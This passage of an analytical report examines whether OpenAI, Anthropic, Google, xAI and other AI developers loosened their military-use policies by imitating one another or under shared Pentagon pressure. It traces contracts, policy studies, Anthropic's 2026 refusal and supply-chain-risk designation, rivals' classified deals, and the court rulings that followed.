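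The four agreements were very similar and shared whole passages, including one on refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Anthropic accepted that wording in 2025, although it later refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous lethal weapons. The two positions are compatible, since some autonomous systems, such as supply trucks, are not weapons. But Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast doubt on the limits the companies claimed to have set.

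The common text shows that the Pentagon offered all four companies much the same deal, with some differences. Google, for instance, was to run seminars on responsible AI and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries used the technology.

OpenAI's award came four weeks before the others, but the matching terms and consecutive agreement numbers make it much more likely that the Pentagon planned all four awards together than that three rivals rushed to copy OpenAI. The numbers run from OpenAI's, which ends in 0012, through Google's and Anthropic's to 0015, which belongs to AIQ Phase LLC, evidently the name under which xAI signed.

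Many of the pages are heavily redacted. The Pentagon added to the list of things it was buying as the project grew, but it blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out an entire section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which extended the deal to classified networks. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but a fair comparison was impossible because the Pentagon had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its report in September 2026.

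The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" also comes from these records. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase. After the government lawyer changed their account, a Pentagon spokesperson told The Intercept that no active contract with OpenAI contained it.

The Pentagon does not seem to have made looser usage policies a condition of the 2025 contracts. When OpenAI announced its award, it said that every use had to be consistent with its usage policies. The Pentagon's push for contracts that permit any lawful use came later, with its January 2026 AI strategy (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). The coercion test that Simmons and colleagues proposed requires evidence of pressure. In 2024 and early 2025 the Pentagon clearly wanted the models, but there is much less evidence that it pressed developers to rewrite their rules. The pressure that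 developers shared in those years therefore looks more like an attractive opportunity than a threat.

### One buyer and four competing suppliers

The Pentagon signed parallel contracts with four companies, which put the same pressure on each and gave each a reason to watch the other three. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that they would compete for task orders, the individual jobs issued under such agreements. If one company's rules prevented it from taking a job, the Pentagon could turn to a competitor already under contract.

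How a buyer divides its money affects whether companies follow each other in dropping restrictions. Suppose the Pentagon splits 12 units of money equally among whichever of four developers are willing to do military work, and criticism takes away the equivalent of 4 units from each willing developer. If only one is willing, it gains 8. If two are willing, each gains 2, and if all four are, each loses 1. With a fixed budget, each developer that drops its restriction therefore makes the work less attractive to the others, which is the opposite of downward matching.

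Separate contracts remove much of this deterrent. OpenAI's $200 million ceiling did not shrink when the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google and xAI. If each developer can earn 6 whatever the others do, each gains 2 by taking part, and common pressure is enough to bring in all four. The developers then compete for task orders, and one with stricter rules than a rival loses jobs it could otherwise have won. The same government programme can therefore attract companies into the market and then push them to match the loosest rules among them.

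Officials had ordinary reasons to want several suppliers. Competition can lower prices and protects the Pentagon if one company fails or falls behind. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden told agencies to promote competition when choosing contractors. Nothing in the public text suggests that he meant to weaken developers' limits, but competition could weaken them whether or not he intended it.

The Pentagon had already split its cloud contract among rivals, including Microsoft and Amazon, before any of the four AI developers changed its rules. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and Amazon sold Anthropic's, so both developers had partners that already competed for military customers. The developers had good reason to expect the Pentagon to buy AI the same way.

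The equation adapted from Manski has separate terms for outside pressure and the companies' influence on each other. A buyer that makes its suppliers compete can increase both at once, so an executive who loosened a rule to stay eligible for Pentagon work could truthfully give either the customer or the competition as the reason.

Correspondence from the negotiations might show which mattered more, for example if officials told one company what another had already accepted. The Intercept asked only for final, signed contracts, so the records it obtained cannot answer this question.

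## Developers that faced different pressures

Comparing the four developers that loosened their limits with other developers can help show whether the four copied one another or responded to the same pressures. Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had few limits to loosen, while Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada had their own governments to consider. The comparison is only a rough one, because these five companies sell different products, all compete with at least some of the four, and were each exposed to at least one of the two influences.

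### Thirty policies in April 2024

Klyman's study of 30 developers' usage policies is the best record of the industry's rules partway through the changes. Klyman last updated it on 18 April 2024, three months after OpenAI deleted its military ban and before Anthropic, Meta or Google had changed their rules.

For each developer, he looked first at the terms of service, then at the licence of its best-known model, and finally at any separate document that either one made binding. He read every policy line by line and added each distinct prohibition to the list that became his 127 categories. Then he reread the policies and marked which prohibitions each contained.

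The seven developers that explicitly prohibited weapons-related content were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Mistral, Stability AI and AI2, a non-profit research institute. Five developers restricted some kinds of surveillance, but only AI2 specifically named "military surveillance".

Klyman also measured how similar the policies were, scoring each pair of developers by the share of the 127 categories that both prohibit or neither prohibits. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI were among the least similar to the rest, each scoring 0.7 or less with at least 15 other developers. Anthropic scored below 0.6 with several developers, including Meta, Amazon and Mistral.

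These low scores seem to count against the idea that companies copy each other's rules, but the length of a policy affects them heavily. If two policies contain *a* and *b* prohibitions and share *n* of them:

agreement = (127 − *a* − *b* + 2*n*) ÷ 127

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had 6 prohibitions and the American company Together had 7. Even if they shared none, their policies would score 0.90 for similarity, because neither mentions most of the list. Anthropic had 69 and Meta 44, so they could not have scored above 0.80 even if Anthropic had banned everything Meta did. With a score just below 0.6, they could still share 31 prohibitions, compared with about 24 if each had picked at random. Klyman also counted two prohibitions as the same only if their wording was nearly identical, so his count misses any that a company borrowed and a lawyer rephrased.

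High scores are easier to explain. Baidu and DeepSeek, two Chinese developers, are the clearest example of common pressure. Both ban content that subverts state power or damages the honour of the state, in language that comes directly from Chinese government requirements. BigCode and BigScience, two international research groups, score above 0.9 with each other because they use versions of the same standard licence, which is closer to copying than to common pressure.

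The large American developers did not copy whole policies from each other, but they could still have copied a single decision, such as dropping a ban on military use. If military use had its own category, dropping the ban would change a company's similarity score with any other developer by 1/127, or less than 0.01. Klyman's data also come from a single date, so they cannot show whether one company followed another.

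### Companies with little to loosen

Amazon prohibited weapons-related content in April 2024, but it was also an established military supplier that held a share of the Pentagon's main cloud contract and had worked on Project Maven. A weapons clause evidently did not stop a company from doing a great deal of business with the armed forces, so Amazon could meet the new demand for language models without the kind of public reversal that OpenAI and Google made.

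xAI had even less to remove. It released its Grok-1 model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no limits on what people may do with the software. Klyman suggests one commercial reason for such a choice, which is that customers' cautious lawyers may steer them away from models with restrictions. When the Pentagon signed with xAI in July 2025, Grok-1's licence contained no military clause for the company to delete.

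Microsoft likewise released its small Phi-2 model without a usage policy, and had openly sold technology to the armed forces for years.

Pressure to match looser rivals doesn't easily explain why Google dropped its pledge when it did. Google had been competing with Microsoft and Amazon for Pentagon cloud contracts since long before 2024, and neither had made a similar pledge. If looser rivals were enough, Google could have dropped its pledge in 2021 or 2022. Something must have made the rivals' freedom to take military work more valuable later, and the arrival of useful language models is an obvious candidate. Their arrival would have affected every developer at once, but it would also have made losing customers to a rival more costly.

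### OpenAI's models at the Pentagon before 2024

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. OpenAI still banned military use of its models in June 2023. That month, Microsoft offered GPT-4 and GPT-3 to American federal, state and local governments and their partners, according to its *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government* (2023). The Defense Department was already a customer of Azure's government service. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that an official at the department's Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, had confirmed that the centre would experiment with the models.

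That October, Microsoft gave a presentation on OpenAI's models at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles. Most of the uses in its slides were routine, such as filling in forms, documenting old software, and making pictures of piers in need of repair. But Microsoft also suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training battle management systems, which help commanders identify targets and coordinate strikes.

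The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reported that OpenAI had also presented at the seminar series. OpenAI said it had nothing to do with Microsoft's pitch and had sold no tools to the Defense Department. Microsoft said nobody had yet used DALL-E in this way.

The number of military staff using OpenAI's models is harder to establish. Ask Sage, a platform that gives government users access to several companies' models, had more than 10,000 users in the Defense Department by October 2023, its founder told Bloomberg in an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023). Some of the platform's models came from Microsoft and may have been OpenAI's. The Pentagon could not verify the number of users, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. In *Microsoft Azure's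 OpenAI Service*, Heeter published a records request for the Defense Department's guidance on that service. The request produced no documents.

The official's statement in June 2023 and the report of Pentagon testing that Gizmodo relayed make some experimental use likely, but there is no good evidence that troops were using the models in operations before OpenAI changed its policy.

Even so, the ban had a gap. Microsoft told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's policies would apply. On that reading, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's tools while OpenAI's ban was in place, as long as it got them from a supplier without such a ban. OpenAI's private agreement with Microsoft might have imposed its own limits. Klyman found that such agreements often impose limits, but that outsiders cannot tell how much they change the published policy.

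Microsoft was also planning for more than experiments. On 31 October 2023, ten weeks before OpenAI's deletion, Microsoft (2023) announced that it expected to offer a preview of the OpenAI service to selected national security customers on its classified clouds the following summer. In May 2024 it put GPT-4 in a top secret cloud cut off from the internet, but the Pentagon still had to accredit the system before officials could use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). Microsoft (2025) announced that by April 2025 the service had clearance for every level of classified American data.

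OpenAI may have dropped its ban to match its own reseller, a motive that has little to do with Anthropic, Google or Meta. The reseller was preparing to sell OpenAI's models to customers that OpenAI itself had excluded. Dropping the ban let OpenAI compete for those customers directly, and it would no longer have to explain why the Pentagon was using its models despite the ban. Nobody at OpenAI has given this as a reason, and the DARPA project remains better documented.

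OpenAI's models also reached a foreign military through resale. According to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, GPT-4 made up about a quarter of the Israeli Defense Ministry's use of Microsoft's AI services in the first year of the war in Gaza. The army's monthly use of those services rose sevenfold in October 2023, and by March 2024 it was 64 times its pre-war level. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) put the increase by March at nearly 200 times, using a different baseline.

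Data Center Dynamics reports that Israeli access to GPT-4 began after OpenAI changed its policy in January 2024. If that is right, the old ban may have had some effect even on customers who bought through Microsoft. Alternatively, Microsoft may simply have been slow to offer the model to that customer. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral is the most useful foreign comparison because its rules resembled the American companies' rules. In April 2024 the terms for its paid service banned weapons-related content. But anyone could download its Mixtral-8x7B model under the same unrestricted licence that xAI used for Grok-1, so armies were already permitted to use that model if they ran it themselves.

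On 10 February 2025 Mistral announced a partnership with Helsing, a European defence company whose strike drones were already in use in Ukraine. Helsing (2025) said the two companies would jointly develop vision-language-action models, which turn images and words into actions. According to Mistral AI's *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (2026), the aim is for military equipment to interpret its surroundings, communicate with its operators and help them make decisions quickly. The partnership was at least as close to combat as OpenAI's work with Anduril on drone defence.

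Mistral's partnership became public six days after Google dropped its weapons pledge, too soon for Google's decision to have caused it. Anthropic's deal with Palantir was three months old by then and OpenAI's deal with Anduril was two months old, so either could have encouraged Mistral to begin or finish its negotiations.

Mistral and Helsing tied their partnership to Europe's needs. Helsing co-founder Gundbert Scherf said that Europe needed to assert its strength and that AI leadership was the key to its security, according to Calibre Defence's *Mistral and Helsing have partnered to develop vision-language-action AI*. The companies announced the partnership at the AI Action Summit in Paris. That afternoon, France's defence ministry held its own event on military AI at the École Militaire, according to its *AI Action Summit*. Four months later, Luxembourg's defence minister was among the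 ministers who signed a partnership with Mistral, although its stated purpose was innovation in general, according to the Government of Luxembourg's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025).

The war in Ukraine gave European governments their own reasons to want military AI. Mistral's turn to defence therefore suggests that the pressure on developers did not come only from Washington. It does not show that the same pressure moved OpenAI or Google, and Mistral was not isolated from the American market. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* lists Mistral among the technologies behind an Army platform supplied by Ask Sage, alongside OpenAI's models from Microsoft. According to its headline, the announcement was written by the platform itself, which may explain an apparent error in the list, "LLM3A.3.3".

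It is unclear whether Mistral changed its written rules for the Helsing deal. An exception in the contract would have been enough, so the deal is better evidence that AI developers were taking on more defence work than that they were loosening their written limits.

Cohere is an even less informative case. Its policy contained 46 prohibitions, as many as OpenAI's, but Klyman found no explicit ban on weapons-related content among them, so Cohere could take defence customers without deleting one. Any contracts it won would be evidence of demand from armed forces or contractors, but we could not infer from them whether a Canadian developer with a firm ban would have kept it.

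AI2 comes closer to being outside both influences, because a non-profit institute has few sales to lose to a rival. That also makes it a poor test of the two explanations, since either would fit if AI2 kept its restriction while the companies dropped theirs.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft moved toward tighter limits. On 6 August The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military's Unit 8200, the country's main signals intelligence service, was using Microsoft's Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold an entire population's calls, according to *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025).

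In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, Fortune reported, but it later opened a new review. Investigators examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the Israeli Defense Ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

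Smith said that Microsoft's standard terms already prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the company had applied this principle everywhere for more than two decades. Microsoft did not write a new restriction. Smith also said that it would keep protecting Israel's cybersecurity. The decision followed press reports and came while staff were paying close attention, which Smith acknowledged in his first lines. No competitor had taken a similar step for Microsoft to copy.

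No competitor seems to have copied Microsoft either. EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about their work for Israel and received no substantive answer from either company. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Berger notes that Israeli officials quoted in the local press said the unit had backed up its data before losing access and that its operations had not suffered.

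Google and Amazon may not have been free to cut Israel off as Microsoft did. They share a $1.2 billion contract, called Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to leaked documents described by The Wire, the contract forbids them from doing what Microsoft did, even if their own policies change. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* reported that Microsoft never signed such terms and that the Israeli military still relied largely on Microsoft's servers.

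In the equation adapted from Manski, a company's policy change influences other companies equally strongly whether it loosens or tightens its limits. Nimbus suggests one reason this may be wrong. A developer can loosen its usage policy on its own, but once it has sold a service to a government, the contract may prevent it from tightening the policy again. Companies that would readily have followed a rival in loosening their limits could therefore respond little if that rival tightened its own.

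## What rivals did when Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026

No competitor copied Microsoft when it cut off an Israeli military unit in September 2025. Five months later, Anthropic took the smaller step of keeping two existing limits while the Pentagon wanted every supplier to drop such limits. Its rivals had to choose between insisting on the same limits and signing without them. Their choices are the closest thing to a test of whether these companies influence one another. But the government punished Anthropic before OpenAI and Google signed their agreements for classified networks, so those two were not reacting only to Anthropic's decision.

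### Anthropic's plan to loosen further

Anthropic was still open to military work. In October 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop*, it was planning to expand what national security customers could do with Claude Gov, its version of Claude for them. Agencies would be able to use the models in cyber operations with a person supervising, where before they could only analyse threats. Claude could also make recommendations about foreign intelligence, and armed forces could use it to write war game scenarios and training material. Agencies could also test possible future uses in isolated environments.

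The source told Axios that Anthropic had spent months considering the changes because models across the industry had become more capable and reliable. That reason is unrelated to rivals' rules, although the plan also suited an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly.

According to undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing in autumn 2025 how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. By January 2026, its policy for Pentagon customers allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, well beyond the foreign intelligence analysis it had announced in June 2024.

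Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. It became known for this refusal, but it had given way on nearly everything else under direct pressure from the Pentagon.

### The arguments over any lawful use

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy. His AI strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services, according to Defense One (2026). Every supplier now faced the same explicit requirement, unlike in 2024.

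The Pentagon's case starts with accountability. Voters elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws on surveillance and war, but they don't elect Anthropic. When Anthropic's usage policy forbids something lawful, the company substitutes its own judgment for that of elected officials.

Officials also worried about how exceptions to the two limits would work in practice. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. No commander would want to do that in the middle of an operation. Until February 2026, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, so commanders had no alternative there.

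When a federal appeals court heard the dispute in May, Judge Gregory Katsas doubted that it mattered what the current Claude might do, because AI in three months' time would be "totally different from the AI of today", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The pace of change he described poses a further difficulty, because a customer that needs each new model has to trust the company that trains it.

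Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but considered current models too unreliable to select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

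He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. Agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI can combine those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale, so requiring surveillance to be lawful no longer rules out much.

Anthropic has a stronger case for its limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance. A manufacturer is well placed to judge what its product cannot safely do, and even Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable". The surveillance limit rests on the view that Congress has protected people too little, and the Pentagon's point about accountability is strongest on that kind of question. Still, a supplier does not usurp Congress by declining to sell something, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company.

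The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon should decide whether AI picks bombing targets. He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to settle the question, so that it does not depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. His argument counts against relying on Anthropic, but it gives the Pentagon little support, because Congress did not write the any-lawful-use clause.

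The limits were also weaker than the dispute made them seem. They were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the limits had not slowed the military's adoption of its models.

### Five days in February

Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms first. By 23 February it had signed an agreement to put its model, Grok, on classified systems under the "all lawful use" standard, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon was also speeding up talks with Google and OpenAI in case it had to replace Claude.

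Hegseth met Amodei the next day. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to agree to all lawful uses. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential.

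Hegseth's remark about other vendors is direct evidence that the Pentagon used less demanding competitors to pressure Anthropic. Officials might have said similar things in 2024, but this conversation took place a year after the last of the four companies had loosened its rules.

Amodei publicly refused on Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. On Friday afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. That night, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement for classified networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds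 Anthropic’s* (2026).

Hegseth issued two formal designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). Congress had written one of the laws to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems, and no American company had publicly received that designation before.

The government's conduct did not fit its description of the threat. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The military also continued to use Claude in its strikes on Iran. Abiri recounts that it had built the model too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. The military had become dangerously dependent on a single supplier, which supports one part of the Pentagon's case. Its continued use of Claude also suggests that the model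 was useful in a real war with Anthropic's two limits in place.

### What OpenAI had already signed

OpenAI signed a document with the government on 6 February, three weeks before the agreement of 27 February that seemed to fill the gap left by Anthropic. The Intercept obtained the document, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of its 2025 prototype contract. Its contents are hard to establish, because the Pentagon redacted much of the version it released and OpenAI insists that this was only a draft.

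The 6 February document probably did not cover classified networks. On 23 February, Axios' sources still described OpenAI as "not close" to a classified deal and did not know whether the company would accept the all-lawful-use standard. ChatGPT was already available on the military's unclassified systems by then, so the expansion more likely concerned those systems or further prototypes.

OpenAI was already taking on more military work before Anthropic lost its place, and would probably have continued if Anthropic and the Pentagon had settled. But the dispute seems to have sped up OpenAI's classified agreement. One source told Axios that the Pentagon had contacted OpenAI to restart those talks "with a new sense of urgency", and the parties went from "not close" to a deal in four days. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

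OpenAI said it had previously stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, suggested that it had been content to leave the burden of that work to Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's presence had kept OpenAI out only by making OpenAI's help unnecessary.

### The terms rivals accepted

OpenAI published the main clauses of its Pentagon deal on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI nevertheless claimed the same two limits as Anthropic, plus a third on automated high-stakes decisions, and said its deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's.

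The clause on weapons adds little to existing rules. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If Pentagon policy stopped requiring human control in some case, the clause would no longer forbid the system from directing weapons without it. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The contract gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 2023, in a sentence about testing but not in the one about human control. OpenAI relied more on the technical arrangement. It provides its models only through the cloud, and argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board.

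The surveillance clause is stronger, at least since OpenAI and the Pentagon added to it on 2 March. It now rules out deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal information bought from companies. Amodei had complained four days earlier that the law lets agencies buy such information. On that point OpenAI seems to have obtained a restriction beyond current law, though only on intentional surveillance.

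OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It says it has full discretion over its safety systems, runs software that checks for forbidden uses, and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. Michael had justified Anthropic's designation partly by the risk that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. If a supplier's control over its model were the main problem, OpenAI's terms should have worried him more.

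Two months later, on 27 April, Google amended its existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", Tom's Hardware reported. The terms come from an anonymous source quoted by The Information. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the two sides agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but Google cannot veto how the government uses them. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted.

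| Company | Response to the Pentagon's terms | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Accepted by 23 February | No known limit | No known limit |
| Anthropic | Refused on 26 February | No mass surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons |
| OpenAI | Accepted on 27 February | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Human control where law or policy requires it |
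| Google | Accepted on 27 April | Agreed aim, without a veto | Agreed aim, without a veto |

Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, also reported that in February Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Anthropic refused the Pentagon that same month, but no public evidence links the two decisions.

The Pentagon's wider set of classified agreements, announced on 1 May, also covered Microsoft, Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, according to DW. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reported that one company, which it did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Pentagon was evidently willing to sign contracts with some conditions, as long as it was comfortable with the wording.

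### Protest at the companies that signed

More than 560 Google employees wrote to Pichai on 27 April, urging him to refuse a classified military deal. News of the agreement broke within a day, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. In 2018, Google had backed away from Project Maven after a much larger employee letter. This time executives did not wait to see whether the protest would grow. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who later left, publicly complained that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

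Google's public response used its competitors' example in a way that its 2025 explanations had not. A spokesperson said that the company was proud to be part of "a broad consortium of leading AI labs" and other technology companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The spokesperson also told Axios that Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Companies like to present themselves as part of a group, so the phrasing is weak evidence of why Google signed. But it is what an executive would say to benefit from a legitimacy effect, and by April there were real precedents to cite.

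OpenAI was the first of the companies that claimed limits to make a deal, and it met more visible opposition. On 6 March protesters brought model killer robots to Capitol Hill to object to its contract. OpenAI had already tightened the contract's surveillance clause. It presented the change as a clarification, but the earlier text had lasted only three days, and criticism is a likely reason for the change. Amodei had also attacked the deal in a memo to Anthropic staff that dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". The memo reached the press only on 4 March, after OpenAI had revised the clause, and he apologised for its tone the next day in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

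Some people in the industry took Anthropic's side in court. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies signed a brief arguing that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Trade associations for government contractors, whose members feared similar treatment, described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked it to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted. None of these supporters stopped supplying the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf.

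### What the courts decided

Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Unrebutted evidence also showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once a customer has installed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She added that the Pentagon could still buy its AI from another supplier.

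In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the other designation. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, dissented.

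On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

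In June, President Trump extended the pressure to every supplier. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required agencies to make sure that no company could prevent the use of an AI system on which their missions depend, or materially change it without government approval. OpenAI's discretion over its safety software could conflict with that requirement, because the software can prevent a use by blocking a request. Trump also ordered an update of the directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the new version requires human control in fewer cases, OpenAI's contract may forbid less than it did in February.

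### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

On 8 July OpenAI published national security principles. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied them to the company's existing Pentagon work. OpenAI again ruled out mass domestic surveillance, but its position on weapons had become more permissive. In February it had said that nobody could use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. In July it objected to systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization".

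OpenAI said that people must decide in advance what kind of target a system may attack, where, and for how long, but need not approve each action. A drone that chose its own targets within those bounds might meet OpenAI's requirement, but would probably break Anthropic's limit, which covers weapons that automate both selecting and attacking targets. OpenAI also declined to rule out offensive operations or targeting assistance, though it promised closer scrutiny of targeting systems.

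OpenAI considers its February restrictions consistent with the new principles, and the contract may not have changed. But the company had moved closer to the Pentagon's position within five months of claiming to share Anthropic's. The principles also resemble the Pentagon's argument about accountability, because OpenAI holds that elected governments acting under the rule of law should make decisions about force and intrusions on privacy.

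### Whether Anthropic's restraint spread

Anthropic's refusal did not stop its three main rivals from accepting the clause it had rejected. All three did so within nine weeks of one another, and Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI had. This is what we would expect if all the developers faced the same pressure from the Pentagon, because a supplier that refused its terms lost its place to others that accepted them.

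The order of events makes the result less decisive. If companies match each other's rules, a refusal should hold rivals back only until one of them accepts the Pentagon's terms, and xAI had done so before Amodei published his refusal. After that, OpenAI and Google would have accepted under either explanation. Only xAI chose before any competitor had accepted the terms for classified work, and it had never had a military restriction, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company with real misgivings would have done.

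The penalty also changed the choice that rivals faced. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which means at least $2 billion, against a contract ceiling of $200 million. A company in a similar position that expected even a one-in-ten chance of the same treatment would face an average loss of:

0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million

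That estimate equals the most the contract could pay. It comes from a company seeking a court's protection, so it may be high, and by the time Google signed, Lin had suspended some of the measures. Government agencies were also working with Anthropic again on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence. Even so, a rival could have agreed entirely with Anthropic and still signed. The government had not threatened developers like this in 2024 or 2025, so what rivals did in 2026 is an uncertain guide to why they loosened their rules in those years.

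There is also evidence that Anthropic's stand led to stricter limits in its rivals' contracts. OpenAI and Google, which signed after Amodei's statement, both obtained language on the two uses he had singled out, while xAI, which signed before it, has no known limits. The closest match is OpenAI's addition on bought data, which addressed one of Amodei's specific complaints within days. OpenAI would have had little reason to reopen a finished contract over that point if it were indifferent to Anthropic.

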